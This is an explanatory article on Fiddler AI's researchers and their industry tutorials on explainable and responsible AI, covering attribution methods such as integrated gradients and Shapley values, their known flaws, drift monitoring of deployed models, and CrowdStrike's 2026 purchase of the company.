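# Fiddler AI's researchers and their industry tutorials on explainable and responsible AI

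## The researchers, the company and the tutorials

Fiddler AI is a company in Palo Alto, California, that sells software for explaining and monitoring AI systems. Krishna Gade, its chief executive, co-founded it in 2018 as Fiddler Labs, after engineering jobs at Microsoft, Twitter, Pinterest and Facebook. In its early years the company worked mainly on predictive models, which learn from past cases to score new ones, such as how likely an applicant is to repay a loan or whether a card payment is fraudulent. It has since moved towards language models and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a company's systems with little supervision. Fiddler's researchers also published papers and taught tutorials at the large machine learning conferences, usually with people from other technology companies.

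A model can predict well for a bad reason, and measuring its accuracy won't reveal this. In the best-known example, from a 2015 paper that the Fiddler tutorials' teachers later cited, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The records were right, but these patients survived because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who needed that care. Lenders have a simpler motive for wanting explanations, because US law requires them to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision.

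Many explanations in this field are lists of numbers. A *feature* is one input to a model, such as a loan applicant's income. An *attribution* is a score for how much one feature contributed to one prediction. If a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30%, and a typical applicant's at 10%, attributions divide the 20-point difference among income, existing debts and other features. The typical applicant here is the *baseline*, the input (or set of inputs) to which the applicant is compared. Changing the baseline can change the scores, which causes considerable problems, discussed later.

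Monitoring tracks a model after it goes into use. The model keeps the rules it learned in training while its surroundings change. For example, the lender might start advertising to freelancers, or a data supplier might begin recording income monthly instead of yearly. The model still returns scores without an error, and the lender may not learn which loans went bad for a year or more. *Drift* is a change in a model's inputs or predictions after deployment, relative to an earlier period or to the training data. Companies watch for drift because it can appear long before the losses do.

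### Who worked where

Two researchers matter most here, and their time at Fiddler did not overlap.

Ankur Taly finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2012 and joined Google the same year. There he published integrated gradients with Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan in 2017. This attribution method adds up a model's gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input. Gade, Geyik and colleagues describe it as Taly's best-known work in the biographies on their tutorial's web page. Fiddler did not yet exist in 2017, but its researchers later built on the method. Taly joined Fiddler in 2019 as head of data science, to develop and promote its explanation technology, and returned to Google in 2020.

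Krishnaram Kenthapadi completed a doctorate at Stanford in 2006, then worked at Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley and later at LinkedIn. There, according to his home page, *Krishnaram Kenthapadi*, he led the work on fairness in the company's Talent Search. He also represented LinkedIn on Microsoft's internal advisory board on AI ethics. As a principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business, he helped shape SageMaker Clarify, a tool for measuring bias and explaining predictions. At Fiddler he was chief scientist and later also chief AI officer. He is now chief scientist for clinical AI at Oracle Health.

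The home page gives no dates for the Fiddler job, but the affiliations on his tutorials suggest he was there from roughly 2022 to 2024, well after Taly had left. They place him at Amazon in 2021, at Fiddler by August 2022 and at Oracle Health by August 2024. Whenever he and Taly taught together, they worked for different employers, so the whole body of work can't be credited to one company.

Several less prominent colleagues wrote much of what Fiddler published. Luke Merrick worked with Taly on attributions based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among players by their average marginal contribution. Aalok Shanbhag and Joshua Rubin extended that approach to drift. Amal Iyer and Bashir Rastegarpanah worked on monitoring text, and Murtuza Shergadwala studied how the people who run models monitor them.

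### Teaching explanation, 2019 and 2020

The series began with *Explainable AI in Industry* in the summer of 2019 at KDD, a leading data mining conference. Gade and Taly of Fiddler taught it with Sahin Cem Geyik and Varun Mithal of LinkedIn, and Kenthapadi, who had recently moved from LinkedIn to Amazon.

The teachers began by acknowledging that researchers still had to define explainability, turn the definition into specific tasks, and find ways to measure how well a method did those tasks. Measurement has remained difficult because, while one can check a prediction against what happened, there is usually no record of the "true" reason for a model's output to compare with an explanation.

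Gade and colleagues divided the session into two parts. They spent an hour and a half on foundations: motivation, definitions, tasks, algorithms, evaluation, and the relevant laws and tools. They assumed no prior knowledge. Much of this part covered the difference between *post-hoc* explanation, which means working out what drove a finished model's predictions, and explainability *by design*, which means building a model simple enough to read. Integrated gradients is a post-hoc method. Caruana's pneumonia work used readable models, which allowed the clinicians to spot the asthma rule.

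Case studies took another hour and a half to two hours. In 2019 they covered search and recommendation, sales, lending and fraud detection. The teachers cited papers on several kinds of explanation. Daniel Qiu and Yucheng Qian wrote about debugging the relevance of results at LinkedIn, where an engineer wants to know why an item ranked where it did. Rory McGrath and colleagues explained credit decisions with counterfactuals, which tell an applicant what change would have reversed the outcome. Liat Antwarg and colleagues used Shapley values to explain why a system had flagged a record as anomalous. An engineer, a rejected applicant and a fraud analyst need different explanations, and a method that suits one may be useless to the others.

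Two of the five teachers worked for a company that sold explanation software, and the other three worked for large companies that built their own. The case studies are companies' accounts of their own systems, so they are good evidence of what practitioners tried but much weaker evidence that it worked.

The group gave the tutorial three more times in early 2020, at FAT* (the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, now called FAccT) in January, at AAAI (a general AI conference) in February, and at the Web Conference (WWW) in April. The AAAI version had more teachers, including Freddy Lecue, a co-author of the credit paper.

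The abstract changed modestly between KDD and WWW. For *Explainable AI in Industry* (2020), the teachers added hiring to the case studies, explained the motivation from five points of view (society, the law, the enterprise, the end user and the model's developer), and listed fairness with reliability and safety among the requirements for high-stakes uses. The references changed to match. New entries included a paper by Geyik, Stuart Ambler and Kenthapadi on fair ranking in LinkedIn's Talent Search, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper, and work by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang on influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training examples that most affected it. The core stayed the same, and both lists include integrated gradients.

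### Who was using the explanations

At the same FAT* conference in January 2020, Umang Bhatt, Alice Xiang, Taly and colleagues presented *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, an interview study of how organisations used these methods. It is the best check on the tutorials' premise because the interviewers asked who received the explanations.

They held two sets of interviews. Fiddler led one set, around twenty interviews of about an hour each with data scientists in technology and financial services whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The interviewers asked how these teams used machine learning, what difficulties they had putting models into use, and whether explanations would help. In the main set, the interviewers asked roughly thirty people at about twenty companies and non-profits how their organisations were already using explanation methods. Most of those organisations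 belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together to work out good practice.

Bhatt and colleagues found that most deployments served machine learning engineers, who used explanations to debug the model. The people affected by the model's decisions rarely saw the explanations. Feature importance, another name for attribution, was the most popular technique. Engineers typically used it as a sanity check, because a high score for a feature that should be irrelevant probably means there is a problem in the data or the training.

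Organisations' use of explainability thus differed from the usual public case for it, which is about transparency towards borrowers, patients and job applicants. Some of the obstacles lay in the methods themselves. An attribution describes what the model responded to, but outsiders can easily mistake it for a cause in the world. A rejected borrower who sees a high score for "number of credit cards" may close two accounts and find that it makes no difference, or makes things worse. Interviewees also worried about privacy, since a detailed explanation can leak information about the model or the data behind it.

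Fifty people is a decent number for an interview study, but it can't support industry-wide percentages. Members of the Partnership on AI had already shown an interest in responsible practice, so the sample probably makes the average company look more responsible than it is. Fiddler was also interviewing potential customers. These biases seem unlikely to have produced the central finding that organisations mostly use explanations internally, because those that care about their reputation have reason to overstate how much they explain to the public.

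In the interviews with teams that had no explanation tools, several data scientists were worried about drift and wanted an alert when the data in use moved away from the training data. The tutorials first covered this kind of monitoring two years later.

### From explanation to monitoring and generative AI

"Responsible AI in Industry", which Kenthapadi and others taught at AAAI, FAccT and WWW in 2021, came first. None of the teachers worked at Fiddler. Kenthapadi and Nashlie Sephus were at Amazon, Ben Packer at Google and Mehrnoosh Sameki at Microsoft. The programme now covered fairness and privacy as well as explanation, and included ways to measure and reduce unfairness. The new syllabus partly combined earlier material, as Gade and colleagues record that Kenthapadi had been lecturing on privacy, fairness and explainability in industry at various conferences since 2018.

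Kenthapadi had joined Fiddler by the time he taught "Model Monitoring in Practice" at KDD in August 2022, with Sameki, Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard and Pradeep Natarajan of Amazon. Earlier sessions had mostly been about examining a finished model, while this one was about models in continuous use, whose accuracy, fairness and reliance on particular features could all get worse after launch. The teachers drew on interviews with practitioners in finance, healthcare, hiring, online retail, advertising and conversational assistants about what they needed from a monitoring system. This was also the tutorial closest to Fiddler's business at the time, and in teaching the need for monitoring, Kenthapadi was describing the market for his employer's product. That is no reason to dismiss the tutorial, especially as the other three teachers worked elsewhere.

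In 2023 the tutorials turned mainly to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. Kenthapadi and Lakkaraju taught "Generative AI Meets Responsible AI" at KDD that August with Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face. Older tools can explain a credit model's output by dividing a single number among a few dozen features, but they do not carry over neatly to a chatbot's paragraphs, and a user's first question about a paragraph is usually whether it is true. Fabricated content, copyright and plagiarism therefore joined the familiar concerns of bias and privacy. During this period Kenthapadi also led Fiddler's work on Fiddler Auditor, an open-source library for testing language models before release.

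In 2024 he taught at KDD again, with Sameki of Microsoft and Taly of Google. He was then at Oracle Health. They covered how to evaluate language models and keep their answers tied to a source, and wrote a survey to accompany the tutorial. Two of the original teachers, neither of whom worked at Fiddler at the time, were still working together on the series five years after the first tutorial.

### The sale to CrowdStrike

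On 3 November 2026 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike announced an agreement to buy Fiddler (Targeted News Service, 2026). CrowdStrike did not disclose the price, but The Wall Street Journal put it at about $400 million, according to Alspach (2026) in *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*. CrowdStrike is reportedly spending $495 million in total on Fiddler and a second start-up, Dreadnode, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It will pay mostly in cash, with some stock handed over in stages, according to Otto (2026) in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*.

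CrowdStrike plans to sell Fiddler's technology, which has moved on from loan scores to AI agents, as Falcon Observe. Deutscher (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* that developers use it to test agents for risks before launch and to find the processing step where an agent went wrong. After launch, it also flags drifting behaviour and made-up answers, and keeps records for audits. A single request to an agent can trigger hundreds of operations, and the agent can read the wrong document even when the servers appear healthy.

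George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent" and told the audience at the company's Barcelona conference that it would explain what an agent did and, more importantly, why. Recording what an agent did is fairly straightforward; a log can show that it opened a file and then sent an email. Explaining why is much harder. The teachers described the difficulty in 2019, and there is still no agreed way to check whether such an explanation is correct.

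CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase in the fiscal quarter that ends on 31 January 2027, subject to the usual conditions. The deal was still pending on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026), and neither company had announced a closing by early December.

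## Explaining a single prediction

Suppose a lender's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 28%, and the applicant asks why. Answering with attributions involves three choices: the method for dividing credit among the features, the baseline to compare the applicant with, and the way to summarize the results, since many methods make a large number of comparisons and report only the average. The baseline and the summary are easy to overlook because software usually has defaults for both. Taly's best-known work at Google was about the method, and at Fiddler he and Merrick worked on the baseline and the summary.

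### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a model's output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. In a linear model, this is the feature's coefficient, and engineers regularly multiply coefficients by feature values to see what drove a prediction. In a neural network, the gradient varies from one input to the next, and it can be zero even when the feature matters to the prediction.

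*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. With an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the output has risen by 1, and x should get all the credit because it is the only feature. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and x gets no credit.

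Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. For feature i, with input x and baseline x′, the attribution is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the model and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). To compute it, an engineer generates inputs at equal steps along the straight line between the two, takes the gradient at each, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature moved. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is therefore ½, the feature moved by 2, and the attribution is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact answer, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

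It is hard to test whether such scores are right. One could scramble the highest-scoring pixels of an image and see whether the prediction collapses, but it might collapse just because the network has never seen an image like that. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would separate a bad attribution method from a bad model, so they argued from axioms:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero score. Plain gradients fail this, as above.
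- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however different they are inside. Two rival methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, fail this.
- Completeness: the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. This doubles as a practical check, since a sum that is off means the engineer should use more steps.

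Curved paths also satisfy these axioms, but the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. The axioms still don't determine a single answer. For a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while a Shapley method gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer was "somewhat subjective".

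The method found faults in real models. In a chemistry network, it gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. In a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they required, it showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

The baseline is the weaker part. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-black picture to represent the absence of any signal. The formula then gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever it contributes, because its value is the same as in the baseline. A loan application has no obvious equivalent, since an applicant aged zero with no income is not neutral.

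### Filling in for a missing feature

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, took up this problem for Shapley values. To compute them, let the players in a game join one at a time, note how much the group's payoff changes as each one joins, and average each player's changes over all possible orders. With M players and a payoff v(S) for each group S, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

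where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i. No other rule satisfies four conditions at once: a player who never contributes gets nothing, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, the shares add up to the total, and the shares combine linearly when games do.

These methods treat the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the methods have to replace it, and they differ in what they replace it with. Merrick and Taly showed the consequences of this choice with a made-up removals company that uses two models to score job applicants as 1 (hire) or 0 (don't hire). One model gives a 1 to all men and no one else, and the other gives a 1 only to men who are good lifters.

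| Male | Good lifter | Share of applicants | Men-only model | Both-required model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The men-only model gives a man who is a good lifter a score of 1. The average applicant's score is 0.9, which leaves a difference of 0.1 to divide between sex and lifting ability.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known Shapley tool. Its original formulation fills in a missing feature with values from applicants who share the known feature values. For a male applicant who lifts well, fixing his sex first raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1. Fixing his lifting ability first also raises it to 1, because every good lifter in the pool is male. The feature fixed first gets the full 0.1 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.05 over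 the two orders.

KernelSHAP, from the same paper, fills in missing features with values drawn from the whole pool, regardless of which features are already known. When lifting ability is fixed at "good", 90% of the values drawn for sex are still male, so the expected score stays at 0.9. Fixing his sex raises the score to 1, whether this is done before or after fixing lifting ability. Sex therefore gets an attribution of 0.10 and lifting ability gets 0.

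An auditor who relied on the original formulation would think that the company weighs sex and lifting ability equally, when in fact it refuses to hire women. The 0.05 for lifting is calculated correctly, since knowing that someone is a good lifter helps in guessing the model's output, but it is a poor description of what the model uses.

| Method | Stand-ins for missing features | Men-only model: sex / lifting | Both-required model: sex / lifting |
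|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, original | Applicants who match on known features | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.028 / 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP | All applicants | 0.10 / 0.00 | 0.050 / 0.450 |
| QII | Each feature drawn separately | 0.10 / 0.00 | 0.075 / 0.475 |
| IME | All possible values, equally likely | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.375 / 0.375 |

The both-required model uses its two features in the same way, yet KernelSHAP gives lifting nine times as much credit as sex. Merrick and Taly called this an artefact of the applicant pool. The uneven credit also seems to be a fair account of what sets this man apart from the other applicants, nearly all of whom are men. Merrick and Taly went on to recommend a similar way of reading attributions.

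### One comparison at a time

They solved this by comparing the input with one *reference* at a time, taking any missing feature's value from that reference. They proved that KernelSHAP, QII and IME scores are all averages of these comparisons, and that the methods differ only in which references they average over. For the men-only model, sex scores 0 in a comparison with a man and 1 in a comparison with a woman. Women are 10% of the pool, so the average is 0.10. The original SHAP formulation doesn't fit this scheme, because the values it substitutes for missing features depend on the features already fixed.

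Since a score is an average over references, its uncertainty can be estimated with a confidence interval. For N randomly drawn references whose scores have standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval is the average ± 1.96 × s/√N. When there are too many features to try every order in which they join, the orders must be sampled, and a variant of the formula also covers the error from that sampling.

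Merrick and Taly turned this into a three-step procedure, "formulate, approximate, explain". The first step is to choose the references by asking a contrastive question. For example, if software gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the references should be essays that did. The second step is to compute Shapley values against a sample of those references. The third is to summarise the results with confidence intervals, after checking that the average doesn't hide differences among them.

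They tried it on a loan model trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender. The model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, too high for approval. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, recently opened accounts contributed 0.10 to the difference and address 0.03, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, recently opened accounts contributed 0.11, address 0.04, debt-to-income ratio 0.03, and credit score and income 0.02 each. A lender that used the first comparison would have told the borrower that credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio had nothing to do with the rejection.

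The references can also be unsuitable. In a model that predicts who earns over $50,000 a year, IME put nearly all the attribution on capital gains for a person who had none. Over 90% of the people in the data had none either, but IME treats all possible values as equally likely, so almost every reference had some capital gains.

The bike-rental example shows how uncertain the summary can be with few references. A model predicted 210 rentals for the 9 pm hour on a day in May, compared with an average of 151. With 100 references, the interval for the contribution of the hour of day ran from −36 to 15, so even its sign was unknown. With the full test set as references, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. Under the formula, an interval ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many references.

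The narrow interval is also misleading. It measures how well the average was estimated, but the average was the wrong thing to report here. It makes the hour look as if it hardly matters, yet in over 60% of the individual comparisons the hour had the largest score of any feature, positive or negative. Merrick and Taly sorted the comparisons into five clusters. The hour added 140 rentals relative to a cluster with an average prediction of 28, and subtracted 247 relative to one with an average of 375. Presumably 9 pm is busier than the middle of the night and quieter than rush hour.

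### A test with eye doctors

None of this shows that attributions help the people who see them. One of the better tests dates from Taly's time at Google, so it is evidence about integrated gradients, not Fiddler's product. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The doctors graded with no assistance, with the model's predicted grades, or with those grades plus an integrated gradients heatmap showing which parts of the image had driven the prediction. A panel of specialists had determined the correct grades.

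Unassisted, the doctors caught 79.4% of moderate or worse cases. They caught 87.5% with the grades and 88.7% with both the grades and the heatmap. Their specificity, the share of people without moderate or worse disease whom they correctly cleared, fell from 96.6% to 96.1% with the grades and 95.5% with both. Sayres and colleagues concluded that in most cases adding the heatmap was only as effective as showing the grades alone.

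Grades plus heatmaps made the doctors more accurate for patients with retinopathy but less accurate for patients without it (p = 0.006). This is a serious drawback because most people in a screening programme do not have retinopathy. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened had moderate or worse disease, the averages above imply that adding heatmaps to the grades would catch about one more case and cause about five more false alarms. Differences that small could be due to chance.

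Google's own summary, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), is more favorable to heatmaps, though it describes a slightly different set of doctors and images. Among diseased cases, the doctors chose the right one of five grades 47.5% of the time unassisted, 56.9% with the model's grades, and 61.5% with both the grades and heatmaps. The model alone was right 57.5% of the time. The margins of error were about 5.5 points, so the gain from adding heatmaps is uncertain. Taly and colleagues saw extra value in the heatmaps when the image was poor, when the model was unsure about a diseased eye, and when there were easily missed signs such as scars from laser treatment.

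With assistance, general ophthalmologists only matched the model, while retina specialists began to outperform it, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Assistance also made the doctors more confident and slower, although they sped up with practice.

The doctors never saw a heatmap without the grades, or a deliberately wrong heatmap. The study therefore can't show whether the heatmaps helped by revealing the model's reasons or just by prompting the doctors to look harder.

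### Where the scores mislead

In the best-known criticism of Shapley explanations, *Explainability is NOT a Game*, the logicians Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) showed that an irrelevant feature can rank above every relevant one. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. A feature can therefore be irrelevant to one prediction even though the model uses it for other predictions.

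Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example in which an irrelevant feature scores higher than the only relevant one. A model has two yes/no features. It outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, it outputs −0.5 if the second is 0 and 1.5 if the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature guarantees the output, and changing the second makes no difference. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Fixing the first feature at 1 moves the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if it is fixed before the second, and from 1.25 to 1 if it is fixed after. These changes of +0.25 and −0.25 average to 0, so the first feature scores 0, while the second scores 0.25.

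This problem affects KernelSHAP and IME as well as the original SHAP formulation, because the three coincide when the features are independent and every value is equally likely. Merrick and Taly's one-to-one comparisons help only partly. The first feature scores 0.5 against the reference (0, 0) and −0.5 against (0, 1), so its score of zero is a misleading average, as in the bike-rental example. But the irrelevant feature scores 1 against (0, 0), twice as much as the relevant one, and no summary of the comparisons will fix that. The counterexamples don't carry over directly to integrated gradients, which needs a model with gradients.

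Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in roughly one in ten individual predictions, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in fewer than one in 500. These are toy functions with uniform inputs, so the results are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in a real credit model, but they do refute the idea that Shapley's axioms guarantee a sensible ranking.

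The group's *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the fault to the payoff rather than to Shapley values as such. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) replace that payoff in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*. Their payoff for a set of features is 1 if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, or one close enough to it, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, the first feature then scores 1 and the second scores 0.

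Checking such guarantees is slow for large models, so their tool, nuSHAP, only checks whether any input in a sample contradicts them. They compared its top-ranked features with those of the SHAP tool, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings). The average was 0.84 on a flower dataset with four features, 0.37 on census data and 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the gaps to errors in SHAP. That conclusion seems premature for the digits, because each image has 784 pixels and the sample held about 2,900 images. A few fixed pixels may look sufficient only because nothing in the sample contradicts them. The comparison also doesn't measure which ranking is more useful to people.

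Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, identify a problem that does affect integrated gradients. Their theorems cover any method that is complete, in the sense above, and linear, meaning that when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP meet both conditions. The original SHAP formulation strictly does not, because it gave lifting ability a score of 0.05 in a model that ignores it, which is itself a flaw. For reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores from the covered methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output would respond if a feature changed near its current value.

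The one-feature function from earlier shows why. Completeness gives x a score of 1 for any function that equals 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at the input of 2, whether the function is rising, falling or flat at 2. The plain gradient of 0, which had looked like a failure, was the right answer for someone who wanted to know what a small change in x would do.

The theorems cover the worst case, so they don't show how well the scores work on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and found that they could fail there too. Linear models are an exception, because most attribution methods describe them correctly.

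So the loan model's score of 0.11 for recently opened accounts does not show that the model would rate the borrower as safer with fewer of them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a much simpler way to find out, which is to change the input and run the model again. People don't always do this, even when a lot is at stake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on a trial's survival results.

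## Watching a deployed model for drift and unfair results

A lender could explain every score its model gives and still not notice that the model had stopped working well, because the problem only shows across thousands of applicants. Defaults are the best evidence, but they come late, and the lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. It can measure drift in inputs and predictions right away, but drift is an imperfect sign that the model has gotten worse.

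### Deciding what to measure

Fiddler researchers and a Harvard colleague interviewed thirteen people who build or need monitoring tools, in fields such as banking, insurance, retail and advertising, for *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022). The interviewees had 2.7 years of experience on average, and the researchers classed four of them as experts. All thirteen wanted to monitor model accuracy and data drift. They saw data integrity, meaning accurate, complete and consistent inputs and outputs, as the bare minimum. Five also brought up fairness. Demand for fairness monitoring came mainly from banks, and the interviewees attributed it to regulation and fines.

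Amazon, Kenthapadi's previous employer, already sold such a tool, SageMaker Model Monitor. It records a live model's inputs and predictions, compares them with a baseline such as the training data, and alerts the customer when they differ too much. Customers can also track bias and attributions after launch with SageMaker Clarify, which Kenthapadi helped shape. Shergadwala and colleagues cite Model Monitor as an example of detecting drift with confidence intervals, which practitioners often prefer because the more advanced statistical tests need a lot of tuning.

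### Scoring a change

A common drift score is the population stability index (PSI). To compute it, an engineer sorts the values of a feature into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin before and after:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share in bin i during the baseline period and qᵢ is the share now. Suppose half of a lender's applicants used to apply by phone and half by computer, and the split is now 70/30. The phone bin contributes (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.067, and the computer bin contributes (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.102. The total is about 0.17. A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats anything below 0.1 as stable and anything above 0.25 as a major shift, so this one would deserve a look.

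The score ignores sample size, so a 70/30 split gives a PSI of 0.17 whether there are 20 applicants or 20,000. With 20,000, the split is certainly a real change, but with 20, chance alone would produce one at least that uneven more than a tenth of the time.

It also doesn't account for how much the model relies on each feature. If the lender's model gives no weight to how people apply, the shift from computers to phones doesn't change its predictions, and the alert is a false alarm. A lender that monitors two hundred features, many of which barely affect the model, can expect many false alarms.

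The reverse can happen too. Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021), in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, give an example with a model that computes xz + y + z:

| Period | Cases (x, y, z) | Predictions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3) | 3, 8, 15 | 8.7 |
| After | (3, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) | 9, 8, 6 | 7.7 |

Each feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 once in each period, so its drift score is zero. The predictions changed because the features now occur in different combinations. Monitoring the features one by one would miss this, so Shanbhag and colleagues start from the predictions and work back to the features.

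### Tracing the change to a feature

They begin with two equal-sized samples of cases, one old and one new, and measure the distance between the two sets of predictions. One of their preferred measures is the Wasserstein-1 distance. To calculate it, they sort both sets of predictions, pair them in order from lowest to highest, and average the absolute differences within each pair. For a model that predicts salaries, the result is in dollars, which is easier to interpret than the PSI. The measure also detects changes that comparing averages would miss. For example, predictions of 0 and 2 have the same average as predictions of 1 and 1, but the Wasserstein-1 distance between them is 1.

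Shapley values then divide this distance among the features. The features are the players again, but the payoff is now the drift in the whole sample instead of one applicant's score. Each feature keeps its value from the paired old case until it joins, then takes its new value, which changes the distance. Averaging these changes over all orders of joining gives each feature's share of the drift. For models with gradients, Shanbhag and colleagues offer a version based on integrated gradients. The players can also be smaller units, such as one feature on one day, which helps find when a fault began.

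They tried the method on made-up job applicants and a simple salary formula. The formula adds $20,000 for working in Springfield, where 70% of the applicants are, and $100 for each year of experience. On the second of three days, a bug changes "Springfield" to "springfield". The model doesn't recognise the lower-case name, so it treats everyone as living in the lower-paid town. This should lower the average prediction by about $14,000, and the method correctly attributed most of the drop on day two to location.

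A rival method, by Fábio Pinto and colleagues, trains a second model to tell old data from new and attributes the drift to the features that model relies on most. It also found the location bug. But when Shanbhag and colleagues made years of experience drift as well, the method attributed most of the drift to experience, even though five more years for every applicant would have raised the average salary by only $500. The method had measured how well experience distinguished old data from new, rather than how much it changed the predictions.

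However, the choice of distance affects the answer. Suppose a model computes x − y, and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 2). The prediction falls from 0 to −1. Dividing up the plain difference gives x a share of +1 and y a share of −2. Dividing up the Wasserstein-1 distance attributes the whole change to y, so an engineer wouldn't learn that x had partly offset the fall. Shanbhag and colleagues see this as a matter of choice. They also acknowledge that the method can be slow. They tested it only on artificial data with faults they had planted, which showed that it can find a clear cause, but not how well it works when a dozen real features shift slightly at once. Others are still working on the problem. *ShapShift* (2026), for example, explains shifts in predictions through subgroups of the data.

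### When the input is text

A customer's message has no income or address to sort into bins, so the usual substitute is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Ordinary bins are impractical with hundreds of numbers per text. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) instead group the embeddings into clusters and use each cluster as a bin. A standard score such as the PSI can then measure how the clusters' shares have changed. If refund requests formed one cluster and all other messages formed a second, a rise in refund requests from 50% to 70% of a shop's messages would again give a score of 0.17. Fiddler AI's *Monitoring Natural Language Processing and Computer Vision Models Part 3* demonstrates the approach with OpenAI embeddings of 20 Newsgroups, a public collection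 of texts labelled by topic.

Gupta and colleagues found that embeddings from large language models were more sensitive to drift than those from older algorithms. They proposed considering this sensitivity when choosing a language model. By then the method had been running in Fiddler's monitoring product for 18 months.

Sensitivity helps catch a change early, but maximising it can cause alarms over harmless changes. The comparison shows which embeddings are most sensitive to changes in the texts, but not whether those changes make the model's answers worse.

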